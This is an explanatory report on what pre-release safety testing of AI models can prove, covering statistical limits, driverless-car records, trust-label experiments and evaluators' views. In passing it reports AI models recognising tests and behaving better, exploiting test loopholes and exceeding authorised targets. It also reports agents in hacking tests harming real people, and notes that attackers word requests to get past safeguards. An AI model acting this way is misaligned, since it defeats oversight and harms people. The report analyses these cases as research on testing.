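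Newer estimates could raise the ratio. UQ News (2026) reports that Noetel and colleagues later surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. But their answers would only be comparable if they meant the same thing by "catastrophic".

### What counts as a flight?

A flight has a beginning and an end, and a passenger either survives it or doesn't. AI has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of unit changes what the airline standard would allow:

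| If a "flight" is | A 1-in-30-million risk would allow |
|---|---|
| One conversation with a chatbot, at a billion conversations a day | About 12,000 deaths a year |
| One person living for a year in a world with AI | About 270 deaths a year |
| One release of a new model | One catastrophic release in 30 million |

Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying could mean several things. An AI company could meet that standard per conversation and still cause 80 times as many deaths a year as the airlines do.

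Other answers in the same survey suggest that people don't apply the airline standard strictly. Half of respondents said they would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half evidently did not refuse, although 1% is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. At least 44% of respondents (94 − 50) therefore expected airline-level safety but did not reject that bargain. These answers may be consistent, because patients accept risks from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a painkiller. The survey answers suggest that the 94% were stating the safety they expect of an ordinary product, not the most risk they would tolerate.

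Four in five respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

### Demonstrating control

American voters have endorsed a different standard, which has no numerical threshold. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, including 84% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 79% of independents. Like the people who backed a pause until AI is proven safe, these voters didn't have to say what proof would satisfy them.

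The statement also requires companies to demonstrate control before they build the system. They could only test their methods on weaker systems, then argue that the same methods would work on a smarter one. More trials would make them more confident about the weaker systems, but wouldn't show whether the methods would work on the smarter one.

### Why 90 million trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone tries it, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen a clean run want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value solves:

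(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is 1%. After 1,000, it is 0.3%, which is still 90,000 times the 1 in 30 million risk of a flight. Lowering the limit to 1 in 30 million takes 90 million trials without a failure, or about 142 million if one failure occurs.

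A safe system could also easily fail a test like this. A system that fails on average once in 90 million trials is three times safer than required, but it would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test.

A company could run 90 million trials of a chatbot in about two months by holding 1,000 one-minute conversations at a time. Checking the answers would be harder, because no team of people could do it at that scale. If an automated checker missed half of all failures at random, the testers would need 180 million trials, but if it always missed the same kind of failure, running more trials would not reveal it.

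If a "flight" is the release of a new model, however, the only trials for catastrophe are the releases themselves. If companies had released 300 frontier models without a disaster, that record would still be compatible with a 1% chance of disaster at each release, by the rule of three, even if the next model were no more capable than the earlier ones.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can write millions of questions, but if most are variations on a few thousand themes, they have far fewer than a million independent trials. Users will connect a model to company databases, or rely on it for medical advice in a language the testers never tried. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

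The system also has to stay the same. Developers adjust their models after release, give them new tools and rewrite the standing instructions that guide their answers. Strictly speaking, each change resets the count to zero. A developer would argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence intact, which is often reasonable, but the formula can't show it.

The assumption that fits AI least well is that nobody is trying to cause a failure. Airline passengers don't normally try to crash the plane, but people do search for wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary users might trigger a weakness once in 30 million conversations, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. So 90 million ordinary conversations without a failure are only weak evidence that a chatbot is safe against attack.

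Aircraft makers avoid needing 90 million test flights by building in backups, so that one broken part doesn't bring down the plane. In principle, AI developers can do the same. If a harmful answer has to get past both the model's refusal and a separate filter, and the two fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only about 1 in 5,500. About 16,400 trials of each without a failure would show that. But the two safeguards probably don't fail independently, since a request disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other.

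Airlines also learned from failures in service. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* compares AI companies to the early aviation industry because they work mostly alone and react after mistakes. It suggests a joint body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and a button for users to report unsafe answers. Much of the airline safety record that people want AI to match comes from learning in service, which can't happen before release.

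### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars suit the formula much better than chatbots do, because a mile is a natural unit and a serious crash is hard to miss. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the formula to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

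Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far, though not without any deaths. By Waymo's count, its cars covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes in an earlier update, so the advantage has held as the fleet has grown.

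The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways.

Results for single cities show why the number of miles matters. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities, but the same clean record means something different in each:

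| City | Driverless miles | Highest plausible rate (3 ÷ *n*), per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's cars are almost certainly much safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but they could still be worse in Atlanta, and only more miles of driving there can show whether they are. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it has not obtained a police report, so the true number could also be above zero.

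The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

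The IIHS study covered 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Compared with human drivers, the driverless crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This makes their driving look somewhat safer in the injury figures than it is.

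### How safe people want the cars to be

People seem to want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents tolerated self-driving cars as readily as human-driven ones only if the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

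Human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, and almost 20 times as many serious ones. Waymo's cars would meet the lower of those two standards but not the higher. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

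### Whether the record has changed minds

So far the record seems to have changed few minds. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

The best evidence on change over time is the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which uses yearly probability samples of drivers who know at least a little about automation. Between 2019 and 2025, these drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis but more comfortable with driverless trains and subways, so general fear of automation can't explain both changes.

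Few Los Angeles residents consider driverless cars safe, even though Waymo has a clean record on serious injuries there. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 county residents and found that only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents, compared with 27% for private cars. Uber and Lyft were rated safe by 12%, and the difference between that and the 9% for driverless cars could be due to chance. Some residents may also have worried about how other drivers would react to a driverless car.

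Many people probably don't know the record, and most of these surveys came before the IIHS study of July 2026. But better information may not help much. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while an index of confidence in the technology stayed flat. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 consumers, 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. TechYes reported that telling people to assume the cars were "100 percent safe" made little difference.

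Some objections to driverless cars have nothing to do with crashes. HealthDay (2026) describes a survey from late 2021 in which about 85% of Americans expected driverless cars to put people out of work. Even a perfect safety test would not address that worry, and the same is surely true of AI models.

People with more exposure to driverless cars tend to view them more favourably. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in one said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52% of consumers in areas with Waymo service thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. According to FOX 4 News' *Poll* (2026), 36% of people polled in Austin considered the cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston.

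These comparisons can't show that contact with the cars changes people's minds, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one, and Waymo may have started in the cities most likely to welcome it. Even in Waymo's service areas, where the cars are common, about 70% of parents would not let their children ride in one.

People may use a product they don't like. In 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered riding with it, according to the headline of YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026). People may also be uncomfortable with a technology they believe will be safe. Most Londoners are uneasy about self-driving cars but tend to think the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*.

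If hundreds of millions of miles on real roads have not reassured most people, a list of tests that an AI model passed before release probably won't either. A human backup might reassure them more. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reported in November on a poll in which Toronto residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars on their streets if someone sat behind the wheel.

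## Experiments on labels, seals and official approval

In most experiments, people trusted an AI system more after reading that experts had certified it. The gains were often modest, and some studies found none. People also trusted labels without knowing what standards a system had to meet to get one. A US trial on prescription drugs suggests that people may also read too much into official approval.

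No experiment appears to have shown people a system card or a government's verdict on a frontier model. Participants mostly read about invented products, such as hiring programs and smart fridges, whose labels covered matters like data protection and fairness. The closest thing to a real safety result is the OpenAI test score that some participants read in the study by Hou and colleagues. The label experiments can therefore show how people react to hearing that somebody has checked a system, but not how they would react to news about dangerous abilities.

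### How much a label raises trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested a real label with 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes AI system, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes system, such as medical diagnosis, and rated how much they would trust each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation awards after outside auditors have checked a service against 35 criteria, and rated the same two systems again, imagining that both had the label.

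Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium.

Some of that gain may not be real. Participants had just answered several questions about the label and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The study also had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label helped pay for the sample but had no part in the research.

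Randomly assigning people to see a label or not is a better test. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation, and everyone rated the system on scales from 1 to 7. The second experiment added a fuller label listing seven requirements from a European Commission expert group, such as human oversight. In the third, some participants rated a music recommender instead.

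| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in belief that the system is competent | Gain in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128, through social media and direct messages | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Second | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| Second | The same 232 | Fuller | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| Third | 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | Fuller | 0.79 | 0.64 |

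The label raised trust every time, but by very different amounts. The simple label's effect was twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, even though the researchers recruited both groups in the same way. The fuller label had a much smaller effect on the British sample than on the earlier volunteers, who were 28 on average and mostly lived in Germany. The British result, about two-thirds of a standard deviation for competence and 0.4 for intention to use, is the best guide to what a label might do for the general public.

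Even that may overstate the benefit of having a label. In the third experiment, participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", which could have lowered their trust. Each participant also rated a second system, which never had a label. Participants who had also seen a labelled system rated the second one 0.3 points less competent than the others did. If labels become common but remain voluntary, a developer that has not yet paid for an audit could lose trust even if its product is good.

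The two research teams disagree about whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains for high-stakes systems such as medical diagnosis, but they tested each gain separately and did not test the difference between them. The stronger evidence comes from de Almeida and colleagues, who assigned the stakes at random and found no difference.

### Experiments in which labels did little

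Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, although they did increase it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That fits the Swiss survey, in which 49% of the answers about who should award a label named the government, 37% named a non-governmental organisation and only 5% named a company. A seal from an auditor that the developer chose and paid might therefore reassure few people.

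A favourable label with no audit behind it seems to have even less effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three situations involving AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change those judgements, though it did make the technology seem easier to use and better intentioned. Because both groups read a favourable word, the study can't show whether either word works better than none.

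The results may be mixed because labels help only when trust is low to begin with. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes this idea from earlier research as a "trust tipping point", beyond which a system seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. The Swiss results loosely fit this idea, since trust rose more for the systems that people trusted less at first, but this could also be because ratings that start high have less room to rise.

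### Why people may overestimate the effect of a label

Surveys often ask people to predict how their own trust would change. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), produced with the University of Melbourne, covers "AI assurance mechanisms", or checks that might make people more willing to trust AI. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that the survey reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries and that 46% were willing to trust AI. Better checks might win over the rest. Questions about such checks can produce very high figures, as in the survey that Noetel reported, where 9 in 10 Australians said that a package including mandatory testing would increase their trust.

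The Swiss experiment lets us compare what people predicted with what they did a few minutes later. When asked directly, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, and 81% preferred AI with a label to AI without one. Yet average trust rose by only 7 to 9 points out of 100. These results are compatible, since the 71% could account for the full 9-point gain if their trust rose by an average of about 13 points. But the 71% figure alone suggests a much bigger change.

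A general question also lets people imagine an ideal check by a body they trust, while an experiment shows them one particular label, which some won't recognise or believe. One Swiss interviewee admitted to often not reading such messages. Experiments probably exaggerate the effect of labels in ordinary life, because participants have to look at the label and usually get an explanation of it.

Most of these experiments also measured only what people said about a product they would never use. One study instead had 644 people work with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, reports that before people used the system, they trusted it slightly more if it was certified (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). After they had used it, certification no longer directly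 affected trust, and the system's actual reliability mattered most.

Certification made people more disappointed with a system that performed badly, and that disappointment lowered their trust. But people who believed an unreliable system was certified were also more likely to follow its advice when it was right.

So people who can see a system's mistakes will probably correct their first impression of its label, but they can't do this for many of the dangers that frontier-model testers look for. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals will never find out whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, so they can judge that risk only by the label.

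### Trust in a label with no standard behind it

A label can influence people who don't know what it measures. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the products had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Participants read about the seven European criteria behind the label but weren't told how well a product had to meet them to get a green light. There was no such threshold, and a computer had paired labels with products at random.

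Trust rose with each step from red to green, as did willingness to use the products and to pay for them. The Bayes factor for trust was about 7 × 10²³¹, so the colours certainly affected trust in this experiment, but that number doesn't measure the size of the effect. The participants' response was reasonable, since they had read that the colours meant something and little else distinguished one fridge from another. But the result means that a label can change trust even when no testing supports it.

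Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the label, trusting green products more and red ones less. Unlabelled products got about the same ratings as yellow ones, as if people assumed a product they knew nothing about was average.

In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the fuller label increased trust more than the simple label did. It added a list of principles but no information about how the system had performed, so a longer label can seem more convincing without containing more evidence.

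People may also misunderstand criteria that they can read. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven found that "security" meant roughly what they had expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the larger survey, just 55% of respondents thought the label addressed their concerns about AI.

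A seal already on offer in Austria could easily mislead people in this way. Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Initial Information* (2026) lists the criteria for the research centre's seal of quality, which include data protection, fairness, human oversight, economic viability and "digital sovereignty". To qualify, a system must be assessed during its research or prototype phase. A customer who sees "TrustworthyAI" on a finished product might reasonably think that somebody has tested that version for dangerous behaviour, although the seal doesn't guarantee this.

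### What Americans take drug approval to mean

There seems to be no survey of what people think passing a safety test proves about an AI system. The best substitute is a 2011 trial about drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, ran it online with about 3,000 adults. They drew participants at random from a research panel of more than 60,000 households, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

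*Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% mistakenly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% mistakenly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The FDA approves a drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the people meant to take it. Many approved drugs help only a little, and some have dangerous side effects.

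The participants then chose between two drugs for high cholesterol and between two for heartburn. One cholesterol drug had been shown only to lower cholesterol, while the other was known to reduce heart attacks. One heartburn drug was new, and the other had been in use for years. A control group got only this information. A second group also read a short explanation that lower cholesterol may not mean fewer heart attacks, and that rare side effects of a new drug may not be discovered for years. A third group read the same explanation and advice on which kind of drug to choose.

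| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug known to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The explanation changed the choices of 12 to 19 of every 100 people, and adding advice made no further difference. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "nondirective explanations worked as well as directive ones". People seem able to use information about uncertainty without being told what to do with it.

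The researchers acknowledged in Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) that the choices were hypothetical. A patient whose doctor recommends the newer drug may well take it anyway. Almost half of the people who read an explanation still chose the newer heartburn drug, though some may have expected it to work better.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds, and where it fails

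Patients can't check a drug's trial results, just as chatbot users can't check a model's safety tests. Both usually hear only the final decision, not how strong the evidence was. Drug trials and safety tests can also measure a stand-in for what people care about. A drug may lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, and a model may refuse harmful requests in a test but comply when a user words them differently.

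Some harms also appear only after release. In *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug. Its makers withdrew it soon after launch because two patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. It returned to the market once researchers had worked out who was most at risk, but new cases then appeared in the low-risk group.

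But we can't infer from the 39% figure how many people would misread an AI test. Americans have had decades to form an impression of the FDA, and few will have any impression of CAISI. They might expect less from an unfamiliar tester or assume it works like the FDA. "Safety-tested" also has no fixed legal meaning for AI, as "approved" does for drugs, so it could refer to months of outside examination or an afternoon of checks by the developer.

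AI models are also harder to test than drugs. Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after release, and it can recognise that it is being tested and behave better. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI models may be who gets hurt. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the person taking it, so a patient who understands the risks can decide whether to accept them. Better information can help people judge how much to trust an AI safety test, but it can't protect them from a model that someone else chooses to use, for example when a criminal uses one to attack a hospital.

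### What a label would need to include

People's trust can match the quality of testing only if they can tell a thoroughly tested model from a barely tested one. The Swiss label can't show this difference because it is either present or absent. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing label might mean a product failed its audit or was never audited. A traffic-light label can at least show a poor result, but only if each colour corresponds to a published standard.

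A more useful label for an AI model might read like this invented example:

> A laboratory chosen by the regulator tested version 4.1 in March. Testers tried 300 times to get help with making a biological weapon and succeeded twice. The developer has fixed both faults, but nobody has retested the model. The laboratory did not test for hacking.

Each part deals with a problem from the experiments. Naming the tester matters because seals seem to work mainly on people who trust the issuer. The version and date would keep people from assuming that a prototype's assessment covers the finished product. The count of successful attacks gives readers a result instead of a principle. One Swiss interviewee suggested something similar, a label showing how often an AI gets the right answer. The last sentence prevents readers from assuming that the laboratory tested everything.

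A perfect score would also need an explanation, since by the rule of three even 300 failed attempts would be consistent with a success rate of 1%. Judging by the drug trial, one or two plain sentences about this could change some people's minds, even without any advice.

A small label might not have room for this much detail. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, worried that technical measurements might overwhelm or fail to interest ordinary users. Another wanted a central scheme so that companies couldn't all make up their own labels. A short label with the overall result and the main gap in the testing, linked to a fuller report, might suit more people.

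Researchers could find out whether such a label works by varying the tests it describes. Half the participants would see a label saying the model had passed a long examination by outsiders, and half would see one saying it had passed a brief check by the developer. The label would succeed only if the second group trusted the model less than the first did. Most experiments so far have counted higher trust as a success.

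## What evaluators and AI experts say tests can establish

Nearly all AI safety experts who have answered surveys on the subject want models tested before release. Evaluators say that a clean result doesn't prove a model safe, although tests have found real problems and changed several releases. No survey appears to have asked experts how much harm testing can prevent, so it is unclear whether they trust it more than the public does.

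### Near-unanimous support in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what leading AI companies should do to reduce the risks from their most advanced systems. They invited 92 people, mainly from AI companies, universities and non-profits, and 51 answered in April and May 2023. Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

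All but one of the 51 people (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders audit their models and use red teams. Nobody disagreed with the risk assessments or the tests for dangerous abilities, each of which had an average score of 1.9.

Like the polls of the public, the survey measured support for testing, not belief that it works. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and suspect that the abstract wording of the statements made respondents more likely to agree.

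Other answers suggest that the experts didn't think a test before release was enough. Again, 98% wanted companies to monitor their systems after release. Support averaged 1.7 for continuing to test released models for dangerous abilities and 1.6 for pausing development if tests found such abilities. People who worked at AI companies supported pausing less (1.4) than the others (1.9), but chance could explain that difference in groups this small.

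The sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Schuett and colleagues picked people known for work on AI safety and governance, and 25 of the 51 worked at AI companies. Some may have run tests themselves, but the survey didn't separate evaluators from people who write about policy.

### What a clean result leaves open

More recent statements are much more explicit about what tests can't do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, guided their review of the evidence. The review is close to the evaluators' own view, since staff of Britain's AI Security Institute helped run it and one of its writers works at Apollo Research.

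According to Bengio and colleagues, even if a red team finds no risks, the risks may not be low, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use, so two competent teams could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

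OpenAI makes a similar admission about its own product. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and six days later it expanded the section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the limits of its behaviour tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI may have written this partly to protect itself from blame, but it also had an obvious commercial reason to present the results as more conclusive than they were.

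One of OpenAI's own results shows why the warning matters. After an incident it names after Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that Astra's true failure rate is zero. By the rule of three, even no failures in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The test also covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

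It also matters whether a developer writes a test before or after training the model. A model trained on situations much like the test may do well on it without behaving any better elsewhere. In its September changes, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how much they have missed by comparing two teams. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 5 are also on the first team's list. The first team found a third of the flaws that the second one did. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60:

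20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams found 30 flaws, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For AI it would probably underestimate the number of flaws, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

### When a low score understates what a model can do

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to get the model's best performance, as METR warned about its test of o3. Specialists call the effort to get that performance elicitation.

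Refusals make elicitation harder. If a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, the testers don't learn whether it could have answered. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted such refusals as successes to get a deliberately high estimate. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 35. Its raw score is 40%, and counting refusals as successes raises it to 65%. Its real ability is probably somewhere in between.

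The adjustment avoids false reassurance, but it makes models harder to compare. If the next model also solves 40 tasks but refuses 35, its adjusted score rises to 75%, although it has shown no new ability. The adjusted score also isn't a maximum, since a skilled user with better tools might get the model to solve some of the tasks it failed.

For hacking, OpenAI avoided part of the problem by first testing Astra without the public version's safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

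Once a model gets a perfect score, testers can't use that test to measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that its models might have seen the older software flaws during training, which would inflate their scores, so it built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. A score can be too low because the model refused or too high because it remembered the answers, and a member of the public who sees only the percentage can't tell whether either happened.

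### Making a test realistic can make it dangerous

Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests miss risks from new uses of AI, because test conditions always differ somewhat from real ones. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that this has drawbacks.

The institute was testing how well AI agents could hack. It gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

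By 1 October the AI Security Institute had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. It described the incident as one of several in which agents did things during tests that their operators hadn't intended.

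The test was designed to measure skill at hacking, not obedience, but the agents' behaviour was also an important finding. Tighter controls, such as blocking access to the open internet, would give an agent fewer ways to cause harm, but they may also make the test less like a real attack and limit what testers can learn about how the agent would behave online. People who think of pre-release testing as a laboratory check, like crash-testing a car, probably don't expect the test itself to put the public at risk.

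Evaluators are still working out how to test agents. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint guidance on good evaluation practice only in July 2026. They were then also discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

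### Models change after the test

A model that gets new tools after release can become more dangerous than its test results suggested. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

A model can also do more when users let it work for longer. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in AI to methods that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. If testers allow ten minutes for a task and an attacker allows ten hours, the attacker may find abilities that the testers missed.

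Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and experts disagree about how much retesting companies should do. In the 2023 survey, the idea of treating an updated model much like a new one averaged only 1.1, and 14% of respondents disagreed with it, one of the highest shares on the list.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have saved. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak safeguards for such irreversible releases among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety.

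### Models that recognise a test

Specialists use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

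A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 20%, where the rate is:

1% ÷ 0.20 = 5%

If the model behaves in real use as it does in tests it hasn't recognised, 5% is a better forecast than the published 1%.

Signs of awareness don't prove that a model changed its behaviour, because it might recognise a test and act as it would have anyway. Testers also often look for awareness in the model's written reasoning, where it may not appear even if the model has recognised the test. They therefore can't be sure how much to adjust their results for awareness. Good behaviour in a test becomes less reassuring as a result, though bad behaviour is still worrying.

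### What outside evaluators are able to see

Many tests come too late to catch risks that arise inside the company. Developers use new models for their own research before selling them, and an unreliable model could do damage there. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development.

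*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external connections shortly before release. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model can't find out whether the company properly monitors the agents working on its internal systems.

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI wants these "embedded" assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to the findings. It proposes that evaluators check specific safety claims made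 by the developer and publish the results. Readers could then see exactly which claims an evaluator had confirmed.

Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in better access, but events in Britain the same month make its warning hard to dismiss. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

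The parliamentary committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release. It also doesn't guarantee action if the institute considers a model unsafe and the company disagrees. The committee's ten gaps also include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of proof of safety before release. The last gap could be hard to fill, because requiring companies to submit evidence wouldn't increase what tests can prove.

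### What tests have caught

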